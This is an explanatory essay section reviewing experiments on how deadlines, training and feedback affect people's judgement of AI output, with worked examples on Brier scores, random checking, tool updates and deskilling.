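A manager may never get clear feedback on an AI-written strategy memo. Vardi and Sedoc note that some recommendations have no objectively correct answer. Even if the company follows the memo's advice and does well, another plan might have worked better. But the memo will also contain factual claims, such as a competitor's prices or the size of a market, which she can check in minutes. Over time she may learn how reliable the tool is on such facts. That gives her little reason to trust its recommendations, even if every price is right.

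## What a deadline does to the judgement

An account manager may have learned from long use that her AI tool handles prices well and penalty clauses badly, but she still has to apply that knowledge with an hour left and other work waiting. The deadline could change her behaviour in three ways. She might use the AI for jobs she would normally do herself, follow it more often whether it is right or wrong, or become worse at telling its right outputs from its wrong ones.

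Most experiments on time pressure measured only one or two of these changes, which are easy to mistake for one another. Suppose the manager gets 100 outputs, 90 of them right, and redoes the ones she doesn't use.

| | Right outputs she uses (of 90) | Wrong outputs she uses (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet morning | 81 | 4 |
| Deadline, if she follows the AI more but judges it as well as before | 87 | 6 |
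| Deadline, if she follows the AI as much as before but judges it less well | 78 | 7 |

When she is hurried, more errors get through whether she follows the AI more or judges it less well, so a study that counted only errors could confuse the two. But they lose different amounts of time. If redoing an output takes 40 minutes and an error loses 200, her morning habits lose 1,400 minutes in total, following the AI more loses 1,480, and judging it less well loses 2,000. If the deadline makes her own time twice as valuable, her accept threshold falls, and following the AI more loses the least of the three.

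### Puzzles with an unreliable assistant

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments on *cognitive surrender*, their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using intuition or deliberate thought. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand part of the work to a tool but keep thinking about the problem themselves.

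In the first experiment, 359 people in a laboratory tried to solve seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. About a third worked alone. The others could ask ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with the assistant solved 71.0 percent when it was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They asked it about slightly more than half the puzzles, and followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. They averaged 77 out of 100 for confidence, compared with 65 for people working alone, and their confidence didn't reliably fall as the assistant gave more wrong answers.

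Some people who followed a wrong answer would have got the puzzle wrong anyway, because the assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give. Of every 100 people who asked the assistant and got a wrong answer, about 80 followed it, but only about 27 would otherwise have solved the puzzle. The second figure assumes that having the assistant made no difference to people who didn't ask it. Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from people's answers, so they also counted anyone who thought hard about the explanation and found it convincing.

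The assistant was wrong half the time, so it is a poor model for a tool that is right 95% of the time. It still helped on average, because people gained 25 points when it was right and lost only 14 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way regardless of its accuracy, it would help on average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

### Adding a 30-second limit

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds for each puzzle and let another 257 take as long as they liked. Everyone could ask the assistant on all but one puzzle, which the researchers placed at random.

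| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the assistant when they could | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Solved the puzzle without the assistant | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Solved puzzles with the assistant available | 51.9% | 38.9% |

The 30-second limit clearly made people less accurate, with or without the assistant, but they didn't ask it or follow it more often. They followed fewer of its right answers, which might mean they were judging it less well, but the difference between the limit's effects on following right and wrong answers could be due to chance. Shaw and Nave also counted running out of time as a wrong answer. Typing a question and reading the reply takes up some of that time, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from unfinished puzzles rather than bad judgement.

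People could easily come away from this research believing that time pressure increases surrender, and one of its analyses seems to support that. Shaw and Nave pooled all their experiments and looked at cases in which someone asked the assistant and got a wrong answer. Under time pressure, the odds of following that answer, as opposed to rejecting it and solving the puzzle, were about three times as high. But this comparison leaves out people who rejected the wrong answer and then got the puzzle wrong themselves. With those people included, the approximate shares look like this:

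| After a wrong answer from the assistant | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and solved the puzzle | 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong | 6% | 14% |

Under time pressure, people followed wrong answers only slightly more often in the pooled data, and no more often in the second experiment alone. The bigger change was that people who rejected the assistant's answer were much less likely to find the right one. Before a deadline, the manager may doubt a summary as much as ever but be less likely to produce a better one.

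A correct assistant may reduce the effect of a deadline on accuracy. When the assistant was right, accuracy fell with a deadline from 80.0 to 71.3 percent among people who asked it about at least two puzzles, and from 51.5 to 34.0 percent among those who rarely or never asked. But people chose how often to ask, so the groups may have differed in other ways. When the assistant was wrong, the frequent users' accuracy fell from 20.4 to 12.1 percent.

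The third experiment, which had no deadline, tested whether incentives and feedback would help people judge the assistant better. Of 450 people online, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3 percent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2 percent compared with 87.6 percent, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious.

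They still followed most of the wrong answers. When the assistant was wrong, they solved 45.5 percent of the puzzles, compared with 64.2 percent without its help. The payment and the feedback came together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The feedback was also unusually informative because the assistant was wrong half the time, whereas the manager might wait weeks to see her tool fail.

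### Which answer comes first

Anchoring is one reason to expect hurried people to follow AI more. People who see an answer first tend to adjust away from it gradually, and with little time they may stop too soon. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), using a game in which people chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent.

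In the larger of two experiments, 316 people played for 20 minutes. Some saw a clock counting down from 60 seconds for each alien, though they could keep working after it reached zero. Each cell below gives the result without the clock, then with it. Accuracy includes the half point people earned for a second-best medicine.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
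|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| AI's answer shown first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| AI's answer shown after the person's own | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When the AI's answer came first, people under time pressure followed much more of its poor advice. They also worked almost twice as fast, and their accuracy fell by only three percentage points. At those rates, someone would score about 22 points in 20 minutes under time pressure and 12 without it. That trade-off is worthwhile if errors do little harm, but not if a single error can hurt a patient. The measure of overreliance covered only poor advice, so we can't tell from it whether people became worse at judging the AI's advice or just followed more of all its advice.

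Following an automated aid more often can improve results if people were following it too little before. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier research in which people with a highly reliable aid tended to ignore it when they had enough time, and did worse than the aid would have alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow it and did as well as the aid or better.

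In their smaller experiment, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute blocks with and without time pressure. When advice was shown first, overreliance on it was 51 percent without time pressure and 56 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference may have been small because people who had worked under time pressure kept working quickly after it was removed. If that happens in offices, people could keep rushing after a deadline has passed, although this experiment lasted only 20 minutes.

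Time pressure can have the opposite effect when people have already given their own answer. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separately examines the time people had to study a problem and the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. People tended to keep their first answer, but were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to reconsider. The effect of initial study time depended on the task.

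Hurried people may tend to keep whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own, which would explain both results. This can't be the full explanation, because in the alien game time pressure also somewhat increased overreliance when people answered first. But overreliance under time pressure was still clearly lower in that case than when they saw the AI's answer first.

Judging before seeing the AI's advice may also protect accuracy. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people screen luggage X-rays, sometimes with only 4.5 seconds per image. Time pressure made their decisions worse, and an automated aid reduced this effect only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. Even then, people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

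The benefit of answering before seeing the AI's answer seems to depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who overrelied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. Under time pressure, these people got 70 percent of the hard problems right when they answered first, and 55 percent when they saw the AI's answer first. The others were about as accurate either way, but worked faster when they saw the AI's answer first. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that an employer who made everyone answer first would slow some people down for no benefit.

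### When hurried people judge less well

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that time pressure can harm judgement itself, because it recorded what people did with both right and wrong advice. In the study, 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final choice. The AI was right about half of the reviews. People earned 50 cents for any right answer on some reviews, but on others they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn it.

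One group saw only the AI's answer, another also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it, and a third saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. In the third group, the time limit made people less likely to correct their own mistakes when the AI was right, and less likely to keep their own right answers when it was wrong. Following the AI more often or less often would not by itself have had both effects.

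ChatGPT could write an explanation for calling the same review genuine or fake, so its explanations were not evidence for either answer. A person with more time might notice that an explanation would fit a genuine review as well as a fake one.

Without the time limit, people took about 30 seconds per review. The limit allowed them the same 30 seconds, but with the timer on screen they took only about 20, leaving a third of the time unused. The manager may also leave part of her last hour unused if she feels that she has no time left.

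These results call for caution, partly because Haduong and Smith did not adjust them for the number of comparisons they made. The declines were also less certain in the group with highlighting. When the researchers analysed all the kinds of pressure and explanation together, they found no clear effect on how often people took right advice, though people kept fewer of their own right answers. People are also poor at spotting fake reviews, so participants had little knowledge of their own to compare with the AI's answer.

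### When to bring in AI on a longer task

The experiments so far gave people a single answer to accept or reject within seconds. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, used a task closer to office work. They asked 393 people to imagine they were on a city council and a company had contaminated the water supply. The company had offered a settlement in exchange for an end to lawsuits. People read seven documents, some of them biased or irrelevant, and wrote an essay on whether to accept the offer.

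Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to complete an essay. Some had a chatbot for the first third of that time, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all. The essays earned points for each valid argument, reference to a document and comment on how trustworthy a source was, and lost points for mistakes such as invented facts.

| When people had the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
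|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

People who had AI from the start wrote better essays than the other groups when time was short and worse ones when it was ample. This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, but the individual comparisons are less certain. With 10 minutes, they scored reliably higher only than people who got AI at the end, not than those who never had it. With 30 minutes, no difference between the four groups' scores was reliable on its own.

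With 30 minutes instead of 10, people who started with the chatbot came up with hardly any more arguments that it hadn't already given them, while people who started alone found about two more each. Of the people who had only 10 minutes and got the chatbot for the last third, 38 percent said they couldn't use it effectively. With 30 minutes, getting it for the last third helped people write less one-sided essays than people who never had it, with about as many arguments.

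The chatbot had all seven documents, and Zhi and colleagues never saw it misrepresent one in their tests, so the experiment measured how well people work with AI, not how well they catch its errors. But one effect it found also matters for catching errors. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout recalled the main ideas of about two documents, compared with three for those without it. They also judged the trustworthiness of the sources correctly 34 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for those without it.

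If the manager has ten minutes before a call about a contract, she should probably get the AI summary straight away. If she has a free morning, she would do better to read the contract first, because she will then remember more of it and have more to compare the summary with.

### Experts with ten seconds

Klein's fire commanders made most of their decisions in under a minute, so supporters of intuition might expect expert recognition to hold up better under a deadline than step-by-step reasoning. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, which pathologists normally do by eye. They judged 20 images alone, then the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. For half of the images, they had ten seconds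 each.

Working alone, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the time limit and 15.3 with it, a real but fairly small loss of accuracy. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit reduced the share of puzzles that people solved alone by almost a third, and those puzzles require people to reason past their first intuition. This fits the idea that recognition holds up better than reasoning under a deadline, but the two measures are too different for a strict comparison. The pathology experiment also included no beginners, so the experts' small loss may be due more to the task than to their experience.

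With the AI, the average error was 11.7 points without the time limit and 12.2 with it. The experts also moved their estimates further towards the AI's under time pressure. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it, the average rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as stronger anchoring, but relying more on the AI under a time limit could also be sensible. Suppose the AI was as accurate as an unhurried pathologist and their errors were unrelated. Without the time limit, the best weight for the AI's estimate would be 0.50. The limit makes the pathologist's own estimate less accurate but doesn't affect the AI's, so the best weight rises to about 0.56. The experts' shift was about the same size.

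One kind of DNA test requires a sample with 25 percent tumour cells. The researchers also counted how often an expert moved from the right side of this cut-off to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7 percent, and the time limit made no difference, with 19 cases with it and 19 without. The AI moved experts from the wrong side to the right one in only 29 cases, so at this cut-off it did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought estimates closer to the truth on average.

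In the 19 cases with the time limit, the experts' final estimates were off by 28 points on average, compared with 19 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes such errors more severe but not more frequent, though both findings are uncertain with so few cases. Also, nobody judged the images a second time without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with it. Experts often disagree with their own earlier judgements, as Goldberg's psychologists did.

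More experienced pathologists gave the AI less weight. That would help them when it was wrong but hurt them when it was right, so it isn't evidence that they were better at judging it. They were skilled at reading tissue, not at recognising the AI's mistakes. The manager's knowledge of contracts may likewise still help her at four o'clock, but only to catch errors that conflict with something she knows.

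### Queues and competing tasks

A countdown is also an unusual deadline. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because each case is timed. Office workers are in a similar position.

In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2025) studied this kind of pressure in a laboratory experiment. Participants made recommendations to customers who arrived at a faster or slower rate, and had help from a good algorithm, a poorer one or none. They were more willing to use the algorithm's advice when the workload was heavy and when the algorithm was good. Compared with participants who had no algorithm, those with the good one made better recommendations and those with the poorer one made slightly worse ones.

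People with an algorithm to advise them served customers faster than those without one only when the workload was heavy and the algorithm was good, although working faster would have benefited them in every version. This was partly because they could follow the advice and still spend time deciding whether to. In the busy version with the good algorithm, they increasingly accepted the advice by default and became especially quick. A manager who agonises over each output before accepting it therefore saves less time than she expects. Deciding in advance which outputs to use unchecked would avoid some of that delay.

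People may also use automation more as their work becomes urgent. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied a simulation in which a planner matched missiles to missions, with tighter timing towards the end. People used the automated planning tool significantly more under time pressure, but their strategy for solving the problem didn't clearly change. The study doesn't show that their judgement got worse.

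Competing tasks could also do harm by taking attention away from checking. According to Rosbach and colleagues, research on how people use machines has mainly linked automation bias to multitasking. But the bias also occurs when people have only one task, and one suggested reason is that some outputs are hard to verify. These two causes may combine. The manager can probably check a spreadsheet total while half listening to a meeting, but comparing a summary with a forty-page contract takes most of her attention even when nothing else is happening.

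If a phone call interrupts her while she is comparing clauses, she may come back unsure which ones she has checked, or wrongly believe she has finished. A timer or a steady stream of customers doesn't reproduce this problem, so the experiments provide little evidence of how much harm it does. Ticking off each clause as she checks it would at least show her where she stopped.

### Claims that hold across designs

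The table sorts the experiments by what they measured. A dash means an experiment gives no clear evidence on that point. The table leaves out Zhi and colleagues, who measured the quality of the finished work, and Rieger and Manzey, whose main results concern overall performance.

| Under time pressure or heavy workload | Did people use AI more? | Did they follow it more? | Did they judge it less well? |
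|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | No | No | No reliable change |
| Swaroop and colleagues | – | Yes for poor advice shown first, in one of two experiments | – |
| Cao and colleagues | – | Less, if they had little time to reconsider | – |
| Haduong and Smith | – | Less when it was right, more when it was wrong | Yes, with written explanations |
| Rosbach and colleagues | – | Slightly | – |
| *Algorithm Reliance* | – | Yes | – |
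| Boussemart and colleagues | Yes | – | – |

The best-supported claim is that people working without AI do worse when they are short of time. This holds for puzzles, luggage X-rays, tissue images, and the larger of the two experiments with alien patients. Because their own work is worse, people in a hurry have good reason to follow a reliable AI tool more.

Moderate evidence supports the claim that hurried people follow AI more, provided they see its answer before forming their own. The evidence that they turn to AI more often is weaker, with one experiment for it and one against. The evidence that they become worse at telling right AI answers from wrong ones comes mainly from one group in one experiment. This effect may still be real, because most of the other experiments weren't designed to detect it.

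Nearly all of these time limits were between a few seconds and a minute. The manager has an hour, so she has time to search the contract for five minutes if she chooses to. But more time alone would not make her a good judge of the summary. Even with no time limit, when Shaw and Nave's participants consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed its answer about three quarters of the time.

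## What practice can teach, and how long it lasts

Practice might make the account manager a good judge of AI output, but more time won't. Psychologists have been training people's calibration since the 1950s, with fairly encouraging results. Improving sharpness is harder, because it requires knowing something about the errors.

### Weather forecasters

In 1951, eight weather forecasters in Salt Lake City mostly overstated the chance of rain, according to *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976). In tens of thousands of forecasts that the US Weather Bureau collected from around the country in 1967 and 1968, the stated chance of rain differed from how often it rained by an average of only three percentage points, or five for forecasts further ahead. The meteorologist Allan Murphy thought forecasters had improved because they had more experience of stating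 probabilities. He also pointed out that the newer figures came from their real work, while some of the earlier ones came from experiments.

Weather forecasters estimate the probability of rain every day and soon find out whether it rained. The manager doesn't estimate how likely her contract summaries are to be accurate or soon find out whether they were, so any training has to include both the estimates and the results.

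### Feedback on a person's own record

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and state how sure they were of each answer. After each session, the researchers showed them how their confidence compared with their accuracy. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had similar results. The training helped a little on several related tasks and not at all on two others.

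The benefit may last for months. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), the same researchers retested 15 of these people three to twelve months after their training, using 500 questions such as which of two cities had more people. They compared them with 12 untrained people and eight experts on calibration, including themselves.

| | Untrained | Trained | Calibration experts |
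|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68% | 68% | 75% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 65% | 68% |
| Answers given with complete certainty | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Share of those answers that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |

The trained group's calibration error, which is based on the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, was less than half the untrained group's. The experts knew that people tend to be overconfident and seem to have overcorrected.

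Training hadn't made people better at noticing which questions were hard. Across all three groups, accuracy was about 24 points higher on the easy half of the questions than on the hard half. The trained group's confidence rose on the easy half by only about 30 percent as much as it should have, compared with 37 percent for untrained people and 60 percent for the experts. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore warn that the trained group may have done well partly because the test was about as hard as the questions they had trained on.

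The manager's tool is right 95 times in 100. Training on difficult trivia could teach her to lower her confidence in everything, and she might then check too many of the tool's outputs. She would do better to practise on outputs from her own tool.

### Calibration and sharpness need different training

*Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) tested two kinds of training on 84 students who knew little about art. The students viewed slides of artworks and estimated the probability that each came from the later of two periods. One group then saw graphs of their own calibration and got a few minutes of advice. Another heard a half-hour lecture on how to recognise each period. A third got no training. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of right answers, and each cell shows the result before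 and after training.

| | Right answers, hard slides | Overconfidence, hard slides | Right answers, easy slides | Overconfidence, easy slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on own record | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 | 73% → 75% | 4 → −2 |
| Art lecture | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 | 74% → 81% | 4 → 11 |
| No training | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 | 75% → 79% | 5 → 2 |

Feedback reduced the students' overconfidence but didn't help them tell the periods apart. The lecture did help them with this, most clearly on the hard slides, but it made them more overconfident on the easy ones. Similarly, a course on typical AI errors could help the manager find more of them but make her too sure that she had found them all, so she would also need to see her own record.

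Learning whether each answer was right may not be enough to teach people when to trust AI output. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Feedback on their calibration improved it in a single step, between the second and third sessions, while learning only the outcomes had very little effect.

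Simple feedback had better results in a study of stock price forecasts. Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995), in *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, had 68 business students forecast the prices of 34 Turkish stocks for four weeks. Calibration improved in every group, including the one that was told only the actual prices, though students who also saw their own scores improved on more measures. Some of the improvement probably came from changes in the market, because a person who gave every outcome the same probability would also have scored better in the last week than in the first.

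### An hour of training for forecasters

The largest test of probability training took place in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. A team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited volunteers to forecast political and economic events, such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date. The team randomly assigned some of them to training that took no more than an hour. Trained forecasters scored 10 to 12 percent better on accuracy than untrained ones in the first two years, and 6 to 7 percent better in the last two. They kept their lead until the end of each nine-month tournament.

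Taking part in an earlier year didn't reliably make people more accurate. But people who updated their forecast on the same question more frequently did better, which suggests that concentrated practice helps more than experience alone. The part of the training most clearly linked to accuracy was starting from how often similar events had happened before. For the manager, that means starting from how often the tool is right on this kind of task and adjusting for anything unusual about the output.

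Even shorter training can help. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved national security officials' judgements of uncertainty. In an exploratory study by Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the app's more challenging training modestly improved their calibration and accuracy.

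It is less certain how far these gains carry over to new tasks, though practising on varied tasks may help. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an early experiment in which eight people spent four days getting feedback on three very different tasks, including estimating the proportion of blue dots and lifting weights blindfolded. On the fifth day they judged pairs of words, and were better calibrated than eight people who had received no feedback. Nobody in these experiments judged AI output, so applying the results to the manager's work is an inference.

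### Teaching people where an AI fails

Training can also target a particular AI system. In 2022, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues developed a method for choosing the examples that would best teach people a system's strengths and weaknesses. People worked through these examples in a question-answering task, saw where the AI was right or wrong, and tried to draw a general lesson. Those who drew the right lesson did better afterwards, but some people didn't draw it even after seeing well-chosen failures.

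General courses in AI literacy have weaker support. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians who had taken such a course used a language model to diagnose patients. The researchers varied only whether the model's advice contained errors, and physicians who saw flawed advice made less accurate diagnoses. The course therefore did not eliminate automation bias, but because all of the physicians had taken it, the trial does not show whether they would have done worse without it.

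Some courses may change people's attitude to AI without improving their judgement. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the role of a language model going through training, and a control group of 133 did another activity. The first group then rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 points compared with 51.4. But trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 and from 4.91 to 4.54, possibly because both activities discussed AI's limitations. These ratings don't measure whether anyone got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

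Training that only makes people more suspicious can do more harm than good. Suppose the manager uses 84 of her tool's 90 right outputs and six of its ten wrong ones. After a course full of alarming examples, she uses a sixth fewer of each, or 70 right outputs and five wrong ones. Using the times from the 40-minute report example, she saves 160 minutes by redoing one more wrong output but loses 560 by redoing 14 more right ones. If she were tested only on wrong outputs, the course would look like a success.

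This is a realistic danger, because *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* also cites experiments by Cabitza and colleagues in which ignoring good advice was more common than following bad advice. A fair test of any course has to include right and wrong outputs in roughly the proportions people meet at work.

### A practice routine

The manager could combine the most useful parts of this research in four steps:

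1. Before checking an output, write down the probability that it is right.
2. Each week, check a random few of the outputs she would otherwise have used unchecked.
3. Record each result by type of task, and note whether she checked the output at random or because she doubted it.
4. Once a month, compare her estimates with the results.

No experiment seems to have tested the whole routine on people using AI at work. The evidence for each step varies.

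| Step | What researchers have tested | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| State a probability | Calibration training has people do this with their own answers and forecasts | That it works as well for AI output |
| Check at random | Kiyani and colleagues proved that it controls an algorithm's errors | That people will keep it up and learn from it |
| Record by task | AI tools' success rates differ greatly between tasks | That workers can choose useful categories |
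| Review the record | Feedback on calibration improves it | That a month is a good interval |

Five random checks a week, at six minutes each, would take half an hour. If the manager doesn't write down her estimate before each check, she may misremember how sure she was once she knows the result.

### Scoring the estimates

The *Brier score* measures how close probability estimates come to what actually happened. To score one estimate, count a right output as 1 and a wrong one as 0, subtract this from the estimate, and square the difference. The average over many outputs is the Brier score, and lower is better. Here are four entries from an invented log:

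| Output | Why she checked it | Her estimate | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client email | At random | 95% | Right | 0.0025 |
| Cost table | At random | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| First contract summary | She doubted it | 60% | Right | 0.16 |
| Second contract summary | At random | 90% | Wrong | 0.81 |

The average is about 0.25, and most of it comes from one confident mistake. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) uses a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so its figures are twice as large.

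The score rewards honesty. Suppose the manager believes, correctly, that certain outputs are each 80 percent likely to be right. Her average score on them will be 0.16 if she says 80 percent, and 0.20, which is worse, if she says 100 percent.

The score also combines calibration and sharpness:

Brier score = unavoidable part − sharpness + calibration error

The unavoidable part depends only on the tool, and equals b(1 − b) if the tool is right with probability b. For a tool that is right 90 times in 100, that is 0.09. Sharpness is the average squared distance between the success rate in each confidence group and the overall rate. Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the success rate. The table shows these quantities for 100 outputs from such a tool. Two of the people sort the outputs into a good pile of 80, with 76 right, and a doubtful pile of 20, with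 14 right.

| Estimates | Unavoidable part | Sharpness | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for everything | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 90% for everything | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 95% for the good pile, 70% for the doubtful one | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 60% for the good pile, 30% for the doubtful one | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

The last person sorts outputs as well as the one above but has by far the worst score, and could fix it just by raising the estimates. The manager should compare her score with what she would have got by stating her own tool's base rate for every output, not with the score of a colleague who uses a different tool. A colleague whose tool is right 98 percent of the time can score about 0.02 by writing 98 percent every time.

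She also has to allow for how she chose which outputs to check. Suppose she doubts 20 of 100 outputs, and the tool is right on 70 percent of those and 95 percent of the other 80. If she checks all 20 doubtful outputs and a random four of the others, about 74 percent of the outputs in her log will be right, although the tool is right 90 percent of the time. The simplest solution is to calculate a success rate for each group and weight it by the group's size, which gives (0.2 × 70%) + (0.8 × 95%), or 90 percent.

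### How many clean checks are enough

If the manager checks 30 random outputs and finds no errors, the tool could still have an error rate of up to about 10 percent. This limit comes from the *rule of three*, which states that after n random checks with no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence.

If the error rate is e, the probability that n checks find no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. This probability is 5 percent when e is about 3/n. If the error rate were higher than that, n checks would find no errors less than 5 percent of the time.

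Thirty clean checks therefore support a limit of 10 percent, and eighty support 3.75 percent. These match the thresholds for accepting the 40-minute report with and without the deadline. The manager needs to know the limit for outputs she would have used unchecked, and she can get it by sampling only from those.

A manager who makes five checks a week needs six weeks to make thirty and sixteen weeks to make eighty, if all of them are on the same kind of task. If she divides them evenly among four kinds, eighty checks of contract summaries take more than a year. Twenty managers who each checked five contract summaries and pooled their results could reach eighty in a week.

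A clean record is also hard to get. A tool that is wrong 2 percent of the time is well within the 3.75 percent limit, but it has only about a one in five chance of getting through eighty checks without an error. If the manager finds one error in eighty, her limit rises to about 5.9 percent, and she needs about 127 checks in total, with no further errors, to bring it back down to 3.75 percent.

The rule also assumes that her checks catch every error. If they catch only three in ten, as in the earlier example of her year of checking, eighty clean checks support an upper limit on the error rate of only 12.5 percent, which is a weaker assurance than the rule suggests. She can therefore learn more from a few thorough checks than from many quick ones.

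### When the tool changes

An AI tool is likely to change within sixteen weeks, and after an update the patterns the manager has learned may mislead her.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the people who work with it less successful, because the new errors conflict with what they have learned. Suppose the manager's old tool gets ten of 100 summaries wrong, always by misreading penalty clauses. She has learned to look up every penalty clause, so she catches all ten. The new version gets only five wrong, but its errors are in the notice periods, which she has learned to trust, so she misses all five.

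Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's *compatibility*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. In this example, the new version fails on five of the 90 summaries the old one got right, so its compatibility is about 94 percent. An announcement that gave only the rise in overall accuracy, from 90 to 95 percent, would omit these new failures.

The warnings people learn about a tool can also become unnecessary as models improve. A manager who still rechecks every penalty clause after the tool has stopped misreading them is wasting time.

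She can find out faster whether an update has changed the tool by keeping about 20 contracts with summaries she has already verified. After each update, she asks the tool to summarise them again and compares the key terms. This won't establish a low error rate, since 20 clean results only support an upper limit of 15 percent, but it may show that the tool has started failing at something it used to do well. She should also restart her count of clean checks after each update. Her general habits, such as starting from a base rate and being careful with the word "certain", are more likely to remain useful after an update than her knowledge of the tool's weak points.

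### When unaided skill fades

The manager can spot a missing penalty clause because she has read many contracts. If she reads only summaries from now on, she may gradually lose the knowledge she needs to judge them.

The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on screen. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards.

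A drop of six percentage points in such experienced doctors is worrying, but the study can't establish that AI caused it. The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, nearly doubled to 1,382 after the tool arrived. The doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Osmani also found it surprising that they would lose skill in only three months. They may still have had the skill but become used to waiting for the AI to point things out. The study was too short to tell whether their detection rate later recovered.

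Research on learning, including randomised experiments, suggests the same. *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) cites an experiment in which high-school students solved more problems while they had access to GPT-4, but did worse than other students once they lost it. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, AI assistance had a similar effect and also made people less persistent. These findings are a greater concern for a new account manager, who may never learn to read a contract closely, than for one who has done it for years.

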